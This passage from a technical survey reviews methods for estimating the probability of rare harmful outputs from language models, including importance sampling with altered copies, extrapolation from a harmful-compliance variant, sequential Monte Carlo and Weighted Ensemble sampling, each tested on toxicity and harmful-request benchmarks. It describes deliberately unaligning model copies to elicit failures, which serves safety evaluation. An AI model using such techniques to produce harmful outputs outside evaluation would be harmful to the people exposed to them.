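The evidence is stronger for rates near 1 in 100 than near 1 in 10,000. At the lower rate, the reference value depends on about one hit in 10,000 answers, and the upper end of the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for a single hit is about 220 times the lower end. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their references are unreliable at very low rates. They also left out every request with no harmful direct answer, which by their counts would be 82% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B.

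That exclusion inflates the reference values that remain. A request with a true rate of 10⁻⁵ has about a 10% chance of producing a hit, and if it does, it enters the comparison with a reference of 10⁻⁴ or more. They also raised every estimate below 10⁻⁶ to that value, so an estimate of 10⁻¹² counts as wrong by two orders of magnitude instead of eight when the reference is 10⁻⁴.

Some of the estimates are far too low to check with 10,000 direct answers. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated rate of harmful answers was 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ for Llama-3.1-8B, 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 and zero for Qwen2.5-7B. The differences may be real, but a copy that missed the most probable kind of harmful answer would also give a very low estimate.

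Angell and colleagues suggest extending the method to conversations and to models that write out their reasoning before answering. The weight would then have to include the reasoning and every turn, even if the judge reads only the final answer. A thousand tokens of reasoning would add a thousand ratios to the product, and nobody has yet shown that the weights stay manageable.

### Training a copy without examples

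Steering starts from examples of the behaviour, and tuning the settings takes harmful answers from the model itself. For an event with a probability of 10⁻⁸, an analyst may have neither. Yang and colleagues' method, Iterative Unalignment, trains the copy without a single example of the event. It begins with an exact copy of the base model and repeats four steps:

1. The copy writes 128 texts.
2. The program gives each text a surrogate score, which rises as the event becomes more likely, and a penalty for departing from the base model.
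3. It adjusts the copy's weights slightly to increase the average score minus β times the average penalty.
4. It adjusts β, the strength of the penalty.

After 300 rounds, the program stops the training, and the copy writes new texts for the estimate.

In the main tests, the event was the appearance of a particular token $v$ somewhere in a text of $L$ tokens. The surrogate was the average log-probability of that token,

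$$S(y)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log q(v\mid y_{<t}).$$

This score is informative even when the token is absent, because the copy gives the token some probability at every position. The score is also differentiable, so the program can calculate how a small change in any of the copy's weights would affect it. It couldn't do this with a yes-or-no record of whether the token appeared.

The penalty adds up, over all positions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities:

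$$R(y)=\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sum_{u} q(u\mid y_{<t})\log\frac{q(u\mid y_{<t})}{p(u\mid y_{<t})},$$

where $u$ runs over the vocabulary. Averaged over the copy's texts, this equals the divergence $D(q\,\|\,p)$ of the whole copy from the base model.

χ² is a poor choice of penalty, even though it appears in the error formula, because the program can't measure it from a batch of texts when it matters most. In the two-route example, nearly all of the χ² of 64,000 comes from texts that the copy writes once in 200,000 draws. The Kullback–Leibler divergence within the event is only 1.6, but nearly all of it comes from the failures that fill every batch, so the program can measure it and respond.

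This protection is weak. With the same numbers, a copy that never took the more probable route would still have a divergence of only 1.6, the natural logarithm of 5. Yang and colleagues also caution that the penalty can't recover a route the surrogate systematically neglects.

Applying the penalty only to texts containing the event failed because there were hardly any in the early rounds, so nothing restrained the copy. Measuring the divergence on the base model's texts also failed, because those texts almost never contain the event either. The final version applies the penalty to every text the copy writes.

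### How strong should the penalty be?

If β is too small, the copy concentrates on a few easy routes and the estimates come out far too low. If β is too large, the event stays rare and many batches contain no hits. The right value also changes during training, so Yang and colleagues start at β = 10 and update it after each round:

$$\beta\leftarrow\max\left(0.1,\ \beta\,e^{0.01\,(\text{target}-\text{observed})}\right).$$

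The program measures the effective sample size as a fraction of the number of texts. While fewer than 10% of the texts contain the event, it uses the whole batch and a target of 0.005. With 128 texts, the fraction can't fall below 1/128, or about 0.008, so β can only go down in this phase. Once at least 10% of the texts contain the event, the program uses only those texts, with a target of 0.1. From then on, β rises if a few texts dominate the weights.

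Suppose, for simplicity, that the copy could set the target's probability freely at each position of a ten-token text. Where the base model gives the target a probability of 10⁻⁹, the probability that best balances the score against the penalty is about 0.07% at β = 10 and 0.6% at β = 1. Where the base model gives it 10⁻⁴, because the word fits the context better, the best probability at β = 1 is 1.9%.

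At β = 1, the copy would therefore make the unnatural use of the word about six million times more probable, but the natural use only 190 times more probable. The weights would be even only if these two factors were equal. The imbalance may be smaller in practice, because a real copy can't adjust each position independently. Still, the calculation suggests that this combination of score and penalty leaves the weights uneven even when training goes well.

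### Single words below one in ten million

Yang and colleagues checked these small estimates with the reference method described earlier. For each text, it adds up the base model's probability for the word at each position until the word first appears. Each of these probabilities is the chance that the word first appears at that position, so the average sum over many texts estimates the event's probability. For the rarest word tested on Gemma-2, which has a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, about a million ordinary texts gave a relative standard error of 1.3%.

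The reference method is efficient enough that an altered copy isn't needed for single words. Its published error implies that about 18,000 ordinary texts would give 10% precision for the rarest word, fewer than the 38,400 texts used to train one copy. The words are useful as a test because their probabilities are known. For the test to be informative about other events, the trained copies had to estimate those probabilities from weighted occurrences of the word, without the reference method's shortcut.

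The standard of accuracy was again that 95% of repeated estimates should fall within a factor of ten of the reference. For words with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the typical requirements were:

| Model and text length | Texts from the trained copy | Direct samples | Gain in samples | Gain in computing time, with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 10 tokens | 349 | 87 million | 250,000 | 1,750 |
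| GPT-2 Small, 30 tokens | 255 | 77 million | 300,000 | 1,660 |
| GPT-2 Small, 50 tokens | 1,103 | 92 million | 84,000 | 949 |
| Gemma-2, 10 tokens | 1,445 | 135 million | 93,000 | about 2,000 |

The first four gains in each column are averages over ten words or ratios of such averages, except the last entry for Gemma-2, which is a rough calculation from the published timings. For ten-token texts from GPT-2 Small, the trained copy took under four minutes of computing time, including training, while direct sampling would have taken more than four and a half days.

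The trained copies gave estimates within 36% of the reference value for all five tokens used to test annealed chains. The annealed chains had missed three of those tokens completely. The target appeared in 17% to 62% of the copies' texts.

The weights were still very uneven. If they were equal, a copy that produced the target in a quarter of its texts would need about 11 texts to meet the factor-of-ten standard, rather than several hundred. For GPT-2 Small words with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, estimates from 128 texts were typically accurate only to within a factor of 15 in 95% of cases.

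The gains also shrink as the required accuracy increases. For GPT-2 Small words with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, they stay above 800-fold, with training included, at every accuracy in the published comparison. But the strictest accuracy tested was to within a factor of about three, so the results don't show what 10% precision would require.

Yang and colleagues also trained simpler copies that added one adjustable vector to the activations or to the output scores. These copies lost more of their advantage as the standard became stricter, which suggests that being able to change the model's weights helps control the importance weights. Yang and colleagues did not directly test Angell and colleagues' method, because it needs examples of the event.

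### Word combinations and common events

Events that required three words gave much smaller gains. All ten combinations used GPT-2 Small and ten-token texts. The rarest event was "the", "was" and "connect" appearing in that order, with other words allowed in between, at a probability of 1.25 × 10⁻⁶. The trained copy needed 1,152 texts where direct sampling needed 2.4 million, a gain of about 2,090 in samples but only 35 in computing time. When the same three words could appear in any order, the gains were 196 in samples and 11 in computing time.

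The computing gain is smaller for these combinations partly because they are more common than the single words in the table, so direct sampling takes less computing time. The published gains imply that the altered copy takes about 310 seconds for the ordered combination, including training, compared with about 230 for a typical single word. Most of the drop in the gain therefore comes from the shorter time for direct sampling, rather than the longer time for the altered copy.

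The sample counts are a better sign of difficulty. The unordered combination needed 4,096 texts, nearly twelve times as many as a typical single word. Three words can appear in six orders, and the copy has to make all six more common. Real failures may occur in many more ways than that.

For common events, training the copy takes more computing time than it saves. The words "the", "was" and "and" appear together, in any order, in about 0.7% of ordinary texts. Direct sampling needs 455 texts to meet the standard and the trained copy needs 256, but with training included, the copy takes nearly 150 times as much computing time. Using a trained copy took more total time than direct sampling for six of the ten combinations.

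Training one copy for a single word takes about as long as generating 46,000 ordinary texts. Direct sampling needs about $3/\mu$ texts to meet the factor-of-ten standard, so the two take equal time when the probability $\mu$ is near 6 × 10⁻⁵. Text length hardly changes this break-even point, because longer texts slow training and direct sampling in proportion. Liu and colleagues list the extra learning among the drawbacks of methods that rely on a separate proposal distribution.

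Yang and colleagues also used an event with a score and a threshold, as in the readability experiment. A simple classifier added up a weight for each word and converted the total into a probability that the text was profane. At the strictest threshold, 0.999, the trained copy of GPT-2 Small needed 64 ten-token texts, while direct sampling needed about 35,000. But generating that many texts with the original model takes only about 160 seconds, and training a copy for a single word takes 213.

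None of these events is a realistic safety failure, and no text was longer than 50 tokens. Yang and colleagues chose the events because their true probabilities can be verified. For a realistic failure, an analyst would have to design a surrogate that covers every important way the failure can occur, and would have no reference probability to check whether any were missing.

### Extrapolating without weights

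Another approach measures failures in altered models without weighting them. In their 2026 forum post *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri started with Qwen 3 4B, a four-billion-parameter model, and a variant that complies with harmful requests far more often. They built intermediate models by averaging the two models' raw token scores at every position. The original model's share in the average is α, so α = 0 gives the variant and α = 1 gives the original.

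They found that once the compliance rate is well below 1, its logarithm falls nearly linearly as α increases. The method fits a line to the logarithms of the rates below 50% and extends it to α = 1. For example, if an intermediate model complies 20% of the time at α = 0.6 and 2% of the time at α = 0.7, the line gives an estimate of 0.002% at α = 1. The analyst gets this estimate without sampling any model that complies less than 2% of the time.

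Nothing is multiplied across the tokens, so long answers don't create enormous weights. Pernice and Aranguri point out that the method applies to any test with a pass or fail result, including tests on conversations of several turns. However, its accuracy depends on the line staying straight where nobody has measured it. A weighted estimate approaches the true probability as the sample grows, but if the line bends, more samples make this method's estimate more precise without correcting its error. Pernice and Aranguri describe the straight line as an empirical finding that may not hold in other settings.

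Small samples also make the estimate less reliable. Suppose the analyst in the example had only those two points, with 100 texts at α = 0.7. The expected number of compliant texts there is two, but finding four would raise the final estimate to about 3 in 10,000, and finding one would lower it to about 1 in a million. The published procedure measures at steps of 0.05, which usually gives more points and a steadier line. However, it stops at the first α with no compliant texts, so a point enters the fit only if its sample happens to include a compliant text. This tends to make the line too flat and the estimate too high.

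The test used requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, that the original model had not complied with in 100 attempts. The estimates had to distinguish requests with at least one compliant answer in 100,000 attempts from those with none. A method's score was the chance that it gave a random request from the first group a higher estimate than a random request from the second. Extrapolation did as well as direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer texts, and it did better than importance sampling.

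This is good evidence that the method can rank requests by risk, but little evidence that the probabilities are right, since multiplying every estimate by a thousand would leave the ranking unchanged. The comparison with importance sampling was limited because every text came from the fully altered variant. Angell and colleagues tuned the strength of their alteration and blended in the base model because a strongly altered copy gives uneven weights. An analyst could instead draw texts from an intermediate model, weight them, and use the result to check the extrapolated line.

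The arithmetic behind the intermediate models can also be used to look for unwanted behaviours. Goodfire's *Model diff amplification* compares a model before and after a round of training and exaggerates the change in its token scores. If the training made some unwanted behaviour slightly more likely, the exaggerated model may show it after far fewer texts. The method gives examples of what the training changed, but it doesn't estimate how often the trained model itself behaves that way.

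## Can sampling effort be moved toward the tail while the text is being written?

Splitting methods work on unfinished texts, whereas a tilted chain revises finished ones and an altered copy of the model writes new ones with changed probabilities. A splitting method generates many texts at once, pausing at intervals to copy the partial texts that seem likely to end in the rare event and drop some of the others. Each promising beginning therefore gets many endings instead of the single one it would get from direct sampling.

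### Sequential Monte Carlo

The general form of this idea is sequential Monte Carlo. The program keeps a fixed number $K$ of partial texts, and a function ψ gives each one a positive score for how promising it is. After adding a token to every text, the program computes a weight for each:

$$w_t=\frac{p(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{q(y_t\mid y_{<t})}\times\frac{\psi_t(y_{\le t})}{\psi_{t-1}(y_{<t})}.$$

Here $q$ is the distribution that supplied the new token. If $q$ is the base model, the first ratio is 1, and the weight measures only how much more promising the text has become. The program then draws $K$ texts from the current set with replacement, in proportion to their weights, so it copies some texts several times and drops others. At the last token, the true outcome $h(y)$ replaces the prediction $\psi_t$.

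To estimate the base model's average of $h$, the program averages the weights at each step and multiplies these averages. If $h$ is 1 for texts in the event and 0 for all others, the result estimates the event's probability. If $h$ is $e^{-\lambda\varphi}$, the same procedure samples from a tilted distribution and estimates its normaliser $Z(\lambda)$.

Suppose the program pauses once, halfway through 100 texts. Five look promising and score 20, and the other 95 score 1, so the average score is (5 × 20 + 95 × 1)/100 = 1.95. The program then draws 100 texts in proportion to their scores, and we expect about 51 of them to be copies of the promising texts. If ten of those copies end in the event and nothing else does, each counts as 1/20, so the average final weight is 10 × (1/20)/100 = 0.005 and the estimate is 1.95 × 0.005, or about 1%. This agrees with a direct calculation, since 5% of the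 original texts were promising and about a fifth of their copies ended in the event.

If one of the unpromising texts had also ended in the event, it would have counted as 1 rather than 1/20 and tripled the estimate. A score that predicts the event poorly therefore makes the estimate erratic, but doesn't bias it, because every factor used for copying is later divided out.

The draw adds some randomness of its own, so programs often skip it until the weights have become uneven.

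### Learning to predict the ending

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) proposed learning the score for language models. Earlier work had used information from at most a few tokens ahead, which is little help when the event depends on the finished text. The learned scores, called twist functions, are trained to predict the outcome of the whole text from the part written so far.

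The best possible twist is the average of $h$ over everything the base model might write next. For a rare event, this is the probability that the event will occur, given the partial text. In the earlier example, each of 100 tokens is a rare word with probability 0.01. If the event is ten or more rare words, a text with five rare words at the halfway point has a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ of reaching ten, and a text with none has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹¹. The best twist therefore scores the first text about two million times higher than the second.

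A twist can also guide the choice of each token. The program multiplies the base model's probability for each next token by the twist of the text that would result, rescales the products to sum to one, and draws from that distribution. This requires a twist for every token in the vocabulary, which a suitably designed network can compute in one pass. With perfect twists, every text would produce the event and all would have the same weight, so a single text would give the event's exact probability.

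The perfect twist, like the perfect proxy for a tilted chain, cannot be obtained for a real model. Zhao and colleagues therefore train an approximation by a contrastive method, which compares texts from the target distribution with texts that the current twists favour. When the event is rare, the analyst lacks texts from the target distribution. Without them, the outcomes are all zero, so training cannot separate good beginnings from bad ones.

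*Foresight* (2026) reports this failure in molecular simulation. A related method, controlled sequential Monte Carlo, received no training signal on alanine tripeptide, a small molecule often used for testing, because its simulations contained too few successes.

An untrained twist still gives an unbiased estimate, but typical runs come out too low, and rare high ones bring the average up to the true value. Zhao and colleagues test how closely the sampled texts follow the target by calculating two bounds on the logarithm of the true value. The average logarithm of the estimate gives the lower bound, and one exact sample from the target lets them calculate an upper bound. A narrow gap between the two shows that the sampled texts follow the target closely. But for a very rare event, even one exact sample is hard to find.

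### Approaching the event in levels

One way around the shortage of examples is to begin with a milder event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes the principle for a score $R$ with a threshold τ. With intermediate levels $L_0=-\infty<L_1<\dots<L_K=\tau$,

$$P(R\ge\tau)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P(R\ge L_k\mid R\ge L_{k-1}).$$

An event with a probability of 10⁻⁸ can be split into eight steps with a probability of 1/10 each. Adaptive multilevel splitting uses the current scores to set each level during the run, so that a reasonable share of the samples pass. It then discards the rest and copies the survivors. A Markov chain restricted to samples above the level then makes the copies differ from one another.

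If the samples at each level were independent, 900 of them would estimate a probability of 1/10 with a relative standard error of 10%. Multiplying eight such estimates would give a relative standard error of about 28% and take 7,200 samples in total. Direct sampling would need 1.25 billion samples for the same precision. Real samples at a level aren't independent, because they descend from a few survivors, so the saving is smaller.

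Liu, Wu, Summa and Zheng, who also worked on Weighted Ensemble sampling for language models, combined levels with twist functions in another 2026 preprint, *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models*. Levels make a twist easier to learn because an event with probability 1/10 supplies plenty of examples, and examples of the next level are easier to find among the texts that pass it. The method is still a trained sampler, and Liu and colleagues class it with those that learn a distribution biased toward the event and correct for the bias by importance sampling.

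Levels need a score that rises gradually, so a yes-or-no event again requires a graded proxy. The early levels can also select the wrong texts. For example, most mildly rude stories might become ruder through swearing, while the worst stories begin politely and end in a threat. A program that keeps only the rudest texts at each level may then discard the worst stories before they reach the threat.

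### Weighted Ensemble sampling

Weighted Ensemble sampling needs no training. The unchanged base model writes every token, and the program influences the result only by choosing which partial texts to continue. Huber and Kim introduced the method in 1996 for simulations of proteins binding to each other, and Liu and colleagues adapted it to language models thirty years later.

It starts with $N$ empty texts, each with a weight of $1/N$, and repeats these steps:

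1. The base model extends every text to the next checkpoint. The weights stay the same.
2. The program sorts the partial texts into groups according to a progress signal, a measure of how close each text seems to the event.
3. It decides how many texts each group should have after copying, with at least one for every occupied group and $N$ in total.
4. Within each group, it draws that many texts with replacement, in proportion to their weights. It divides the group's total weight equally among them.

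After the last checkpoint, the base model finishes the texts without further copying. The estimate is the total weight of the texts in the event.

Suppose 100 texts each have a weight of 0.01, and at a checkpoint 98 look ordinary and two look promising. The groups have total weights of 0.98 and 0.02. Liu and colleagues give every occupied group about the same number of texts, so each group receives 50. Each remaining ordinary text now has a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196, and each promising one has a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004. About half the ordinary texts have been dropped, and the two promising ones have roughly 25 copies each.

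If a promising text has a 10% chance of ending in the event and an ordinary one has none, we expect five of the 50 promising copies to end in it. Together they contribute 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002, which matches the true probability of 0.2% (10% of 2%). With 100 direct samples, the chance of seeing the event at least once is 18%.

Copying reduces only part of the uncertainty. Given two promising texts, it reduces the random error from how they end from about 210% of the true probability to about 42%. But the weight of 0.02 is an estimate based on finding two promising texts in 100. Its relative standard error is about 70%, and later copying cannot reduce it. Using several checkpoints helps only if a fair share of the texts reaching each one are promising.

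### Why the grouping cannot bias the estimate

Let $v$ be the true probability that a partial text will end in the event if the base model finishes it. The proof works even though $v$ is unknown. Let the total be the sum of each text's weight times its $v$. At the start, every text is empty and the total is exactly the probability we want. At the end, $v$ is 1 for texts in the event and 0 for the rest, so the total is the estimate.

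Neither operation in between changes the total on average. When the base model extends a text, $v$ may rise or fall, but its expected value stays the same because the base model's own probabilities define it. For the copying step, consider a text of weight $w$ in a group of weight $W$ that will have $n$ members. It is the parent of each new member with probability $w/W$, and each new member weighs $W/n$. The expected weight of its copies is

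$$n\times\frac{w}{W}\times\frac{W}{n}=w.$$

The result does not depend on the grouping or the number of copies. Both may change during the run, provided they depend only on what the program has already seen. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any finite number of texts.

The precision does depend on the grouping. Liu and colleagues show that the variance of the estimate is a sum over checkpoints of two contributions:

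$$\sum_i w_i^2\,U_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_b\frac{W_b^2}{n_b}\,V_b.$$

The first comes from writing, where $U_i$ is the variance of $v$ as the base model extends text $i$ to the next checkpoint. The second comes from copying, where $V_b$ is the variance of $v$ among the texts in group $b$, which has total weight $W_b$ and receives $n_b$ texts. If all texts in a group are equally likely to end in the event, $V_b$ is zero and it makes no difference which of them the program keeps.

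A poor grouping can add a large error. In the example, suppose the program had ignored the progress signal and split the 100 texts at random into two groups of 50, with one promising text in each. Each promising text would then have a 36% chance of disappearing. The copying would add an error of about 70% of the true probability and would not produce more promising texts on average. A program that does this at twenty checkpoints can easily be worse than direct sampling.

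A misleading signal can also make estimates vary widely between runs. If an "ordinary" text of weight 0.0196 ends in the event, it adds almost ten times the true probability to the estimate. Runs without such a text underestimate the probability, and the occasional run with one greatly overestimates it.

### Choosing the progress signal

The score that defines the event can be a poor guide for sampling when it is computed on unfinished text. A toxicity classifier, for example, measures how toxic a text already is, so after a few harmless words it gives nearly every story a similar score, including the ones that are about to turn toxic.

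For the early checkpoints, Liu and colleagues use the model's internal activations instead. They take each partial text's activations from the latest token, or average them over all the tokens so far, and group similar texts with k-means, a standard clustering method. The clusters only need to group texts with similar chances of becoming toxic, not predict toxicity itself. At a later checkpoint, when the text is long enough for the classifier to be informative, the program switches to the classifier's score.

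This hybrid requires access to the model's internals. If a commercial model is available only through an interface, the analyst could still use the score alone, or perhaps a separate text-embedding model, which Liu and colleagues suggest but leave for future work.

### A toxic story about once in 80,000

The first test used TinyStories-33M, a larger relative of the model in the readability experiment, and ToxiGuardrail, a publicly available toxicity classifier. In the prompt, a girl finds a strange old cabinet in the living room and tries to open it. The estimated probability of a sufficiently toxic story, based on about a million direct samples, was 1.24 × 10⁻⁵.

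Liu and colleagues then gave each method a budget of 14,336 samples and repeated each test, by their account, 40 times. They compared Weighted Ensemble with twisted sequential Monte Carlo and with the altered copies of Angell and colleagues. The gain in the last column is the number of direct samples that would give the same variance, divided by the number used:

| Method | Average estimate (× 10⁻⁵) | Standard deviation between runs (× 10⁻⁵) | Runs that returned zero | Sampled texts in the event | Gain |
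|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 12.5% | 44.7% | not given |
| Altered copy | 1.67 | 3.72 | 10.9% | 45.0% | not given |
| Weighted Ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% | 0.1% | 0.18 |
| Weighted Ensemble, score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% | 97.3% | 0.38 |
| Weighted Ensemble, last token in layer 3, then score | 1.19 | 2.93 | 8.8% | 54.0% | 1.01 |
| Weighted Ensemble, average over tokens in layer 4, then score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% | 76.7% | 2.16 |

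The results depended heavily on the progress signal. With the score alone, nearly every finished text was toxic, yet the estimate varied more than one from direct sampling would have. This happened because most of the texts came from copies of beginnings that looked toxic early, so other routes to a toxic story were represented by only a few texts with large weights. Using activations from the fourth layer produced fewer toxic texts but a better estimate.

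The best gain is only about twofold. The spread between runs for that version is still about one and a half times the true probability, so a single run may be far off. Direct sampling with the same budget would return zero 84% of the time. Weighted Ensemble almost never returned zero, but most of its nonzero estimates must have been too low, balanced by a few high ones.

The printed gains can be calculated from the standard deviations. The same calculation gives 0.47 for twisted sequential Monte Carlo and 0.63 for the altered copy, so by this measure both trained methods did worse than direct sampling. This is surprising because almost half of their samples were toxic. Angell and colleagues reported savings of 10 to 20 times in their own experiments on other models and events, so the setup or tuning probably matters too.

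Liu and colleagues emphasise the relative error of the average estimate, which is 4.2% for the fourth-layer version, 10.5% for twisted sequential Monte Carlo and 34.7% for the altered copy. These figures can't be used to rank the methods because both the reference value and the averages are too uncertain. The reference value is based on 13 toxic stories, so its relative standard error is about 28% and its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.7 to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. Nearly all the averages in the table fall within that interval. The average of 40 runs of the best version also has a standard error of about 25%. (Weighted Ensemble's rates of zero estimates are all multiples of 1/34, which suggests those rows are based on 34 runs.) Comparing the spread between runs is more useful, though a few extreme runs can change it a lot.

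### Harmful answers from larger models

The second test used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on requests from StrongREJECT, a collection of harmful prompts with its own automatic scorer. Each method had 1,024 samples and five runs, and 10,000 direct answers supplied the reference. For three of the six categories of harm, the average estimates for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Category | Direct reference | Weighted Ensemble, activations then score | Weighted Ensemble, score only | Altered copy | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo |
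|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.23% | 1.77% | 1.79% | 1.18% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 3.19% | 2.06% | 2.13% | 0.79% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% | 0.40% | 0.57% | 0 |

The hybrid version came closest in all three. It also ran faster on similar hardware than the methods that had to learn a sampler.

But the first two requests are a weak test, because harmful answers to them are common. Among 1,024 direct answers, we would expect 27 harmful ones for disinformation and 39 for hate and harassment. The standard deviation of a direct estimate would be about 0.50 percentage points for the first and 0.60 for the second. The hybrid's reported spreads are 0.52 and 0.76, so it was no more precise than direct sampling. In the second category, harmful answers were also less frequent among the hybrid's samples (2.33%) than we would expect from direct sampling (about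 3.8%).

For illegal goods, a direct estimate would vary by about 0.16 percentage points and the hybrid varied by 0.07, which corresponds to a gain of about five, though this figure is very rough because it comes from only five runs. It fits the expected pattern, in which moving effort toward promising beginnings helps only as the event becomes rare. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo returned an average of zero, as a learned method may when a budget of this size contains only two or three examples of the event.

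None of the main results goes below a probability of about 10⁻⁵. Researchers have long used Weighted Ensemble in molecular simulation for events with much lower probabilities, but text may not progress toward an event as gradually.

### When the definition of the event changes

Developers sometimes change their definition of harmful output. Samples from a Weighted Ensemble run remain usable after such a change, because the base model generated them all and their weights describe its whole output distribution. The analyst rechecks the finished texts and adds up the weights of those that meet the new definition. The proof that the estimate is unbiased also applies to the new event.

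Liu and colleagues tested this with the rhinoceros prompt from the readability experiment. They set up each method for stories scoring at least 5 for toxicity, then lowered the threshold and reused the same samples:

| Toxicity threshold | Direct reference | Weighted Ensemble, layer 4 then score | Altered copy | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (original) | 4.39 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.53 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.72 × 10⁻⁵ |
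| 4.5 | 6.58 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.77 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.53 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4 | 1.22 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.21 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.65 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 2.89 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.85 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.21 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.13 × 10⁻⁴ |

At the lowest threshold, 3, the trained methods found well under half of the reference probability. They had learned to write stories scoring 5 or more, so they rarely wrote the milder ones that also count at this threshold. The reference is more reliable here because it rests on about 300 direct hits, and the shortfall is far too large to be explained by chance error in it.

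Liu and colleagues' theoretical argument for this weakness applies to an idealised sampler that writes only texts in the original event, and so can never produce a newly added text. Real altered copies usually give every text some probability, so their estimates for the new event are still correct in the long run, but impractically noisy. A pool that combines several tilts with ordinary completions should work quite well for a lower threshold, since the weaker tilts concentrate on the milder texts.

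Reuse has limits for Weighted Ensemble too. The texts can easily be reused for a lower toxicity threshold, because the groups already separated them by toxicity. If the new event is unrelated to the old progress signal, the estimate is still unbiased but no more precise than direct sampling, and often less. In the example with weights of 0.0196 and 0.0004, the 100 texts estimate the probability of an unrelated event about as precisely as 52 ordinary samples would.

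### Compared with tilted chains

Weighted Ensemble avoids several difficulties of the tilted method. It has no acceptance step, so it never generates tokens for edits that it then rejects. It also has no burn-in, no tilt to tune and no normaliser to estimate, and its weights are known exactly throughout. Between checkpoints, the texts can grow in parallel on all available processors, whereas an annealed chain has to make its edits in order.

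The analyst must instead choose the progress signal, the number of groups, the checkpoints and when to switch to the score. A bad choice is hard to notice from a single run. An estimate of 10⁻⁶ could mean that the event is that rare, or that most of its probability lies in heavy texts that happened not to reach it in that run. Repeating the run gives independent estimates, but if the neglected route to the event is rare enough, every run may miss it.

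The other weakness is that copies share their beginnings. All 50 promising texts in the example were copied from two partial texts, and copies of the same one differ only after the checkpoint. Each later round of copying can further reduce the number of distinct openings. This is the source of the 70% error in the probability estimate, which no later step could remove. A thousand toxic stories with only three distinct openings are also much less useful than a thousand independent ones to someone who wants to read the failures or build a filter from them.

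Once Weighted Ensemble drops an opening, that opening is gone for the rest of the run. A tilted chain has a related problem because it rarely accepts an edit that reaches back to the opening, but it can accept one, and several chains start from different texts. Copying also cannot help with an event that depends on an improbable first word if no text in the run starts with that word. If the model chooses the word once in a million texts, a run of 14,336 texts has a 98.6% chance of never producing it.

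The main experiments did not include tilted chains, so they can be compared with Weighted Ensemble only by how the two methods work. Dorman and colleagues reported estimates for tilted chains down to 10⁻¹⁴, which nobody can check, while the results for Weighted Ensemble stop near 10⁻⁵, where they can still be checked against direct sampling. A tilted chain seems better suited to a property that builds up across the whole text, such as readability, because edits can keep raising it. Weighted Ensemble should do better when the first part of a text indicates how the rest will turn out.

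## What changes when the prompt varies too?

Tilted chains, altered copies and Weighted Ensemble sampling all estimate the probability of a rare completion for one fixed prompt. To cover many prompts, we have to weight each one by how often it occurs. If $d(c)$ is the probability of receiving prompt $c$, and $r(c)$ is the probability that the model's completion of it belongs to the rare event, the overall probability is

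$$P=\sum_c d(c)\,r(c).$$

A few prompts with a high $r$ can give the same total $P$ as a small $r$ on every prompt, but the two cases can produce very different test results. Suppose $P$ is one in a million and a developer can sample a million completions. If every prompt carries the same risk, 1,000 prompts with 1,000 completions each should produce about one failure. If one prompt in a million always fails and the rest never do, the same test has a 99.9% chance of finding nothing and a 0.1% chance of finding 1,000 failures. A million different prompts with one completion each would measure $P$ equally well in both cases. But a single failure would not show whether its prompt has a high $r$ or failed by chance, so the developer would have to run that prompt again.

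Nobody has a formula for $d(c)$, the distribution of prompts in real use. Researchers therefore invent a prompt distribution, have another model write prompts, or collect prompts from past users, and their results describe whichever distribution they used.

### Random inputs to a small model

Wu and Hilton began this line of work in October 2024 with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2025. They made the model's output deterministic by always taking its most probable next token, then estimated how likely a random input was to produce a particular target token. Dorman and colleagues later studied the reverse problem, in which the prompt is fixed and the completion is random.

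Wu and Hilton used transformers with only one, two or four layers. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, in which the tokens are independent. They ran the models on 2³² random inputs (about 4.3 billion) to get reference values, and chose target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times on average in such a run, so its reference value has a relative standard error of nearly 50%.

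Each estimation method could run the model only 2¹⁶ (65,536) times. With that many runs, direct sampling would produce 0.66 hits on average at a probability of 10⁻⁵ and almost none at 10⁻⁹.

Two of the methods tilt the input distribution toward inputs that give the target token a high raw score $s(c)$, the number that the model converts into a probability. The first works token by token. It uses gradients, which measure how fast the score changes as the input changes, to estimate how much each possible token at each position would raise the score. If $s_i(c_i)$ is the estimate for token $c_i$ at position $i$, the method samples that position from

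$$q_i(c_i)\propto d_i(c_i)\,e^{s_i(c_i)/T},$$

where a smaller $T$ gives a stronger tilt. Because the positions stay independent, the program can calculate every importance weight exactly.

That independence is also a limitation. Suppose the target token ranks first only when two positions contain the same word, and any of 1,000 words will do. Sampling the positions separately can either favour one word at both positions, which neglects the other 999 possible matches, or keep all the words equally likely, which makes matches no more common than before.

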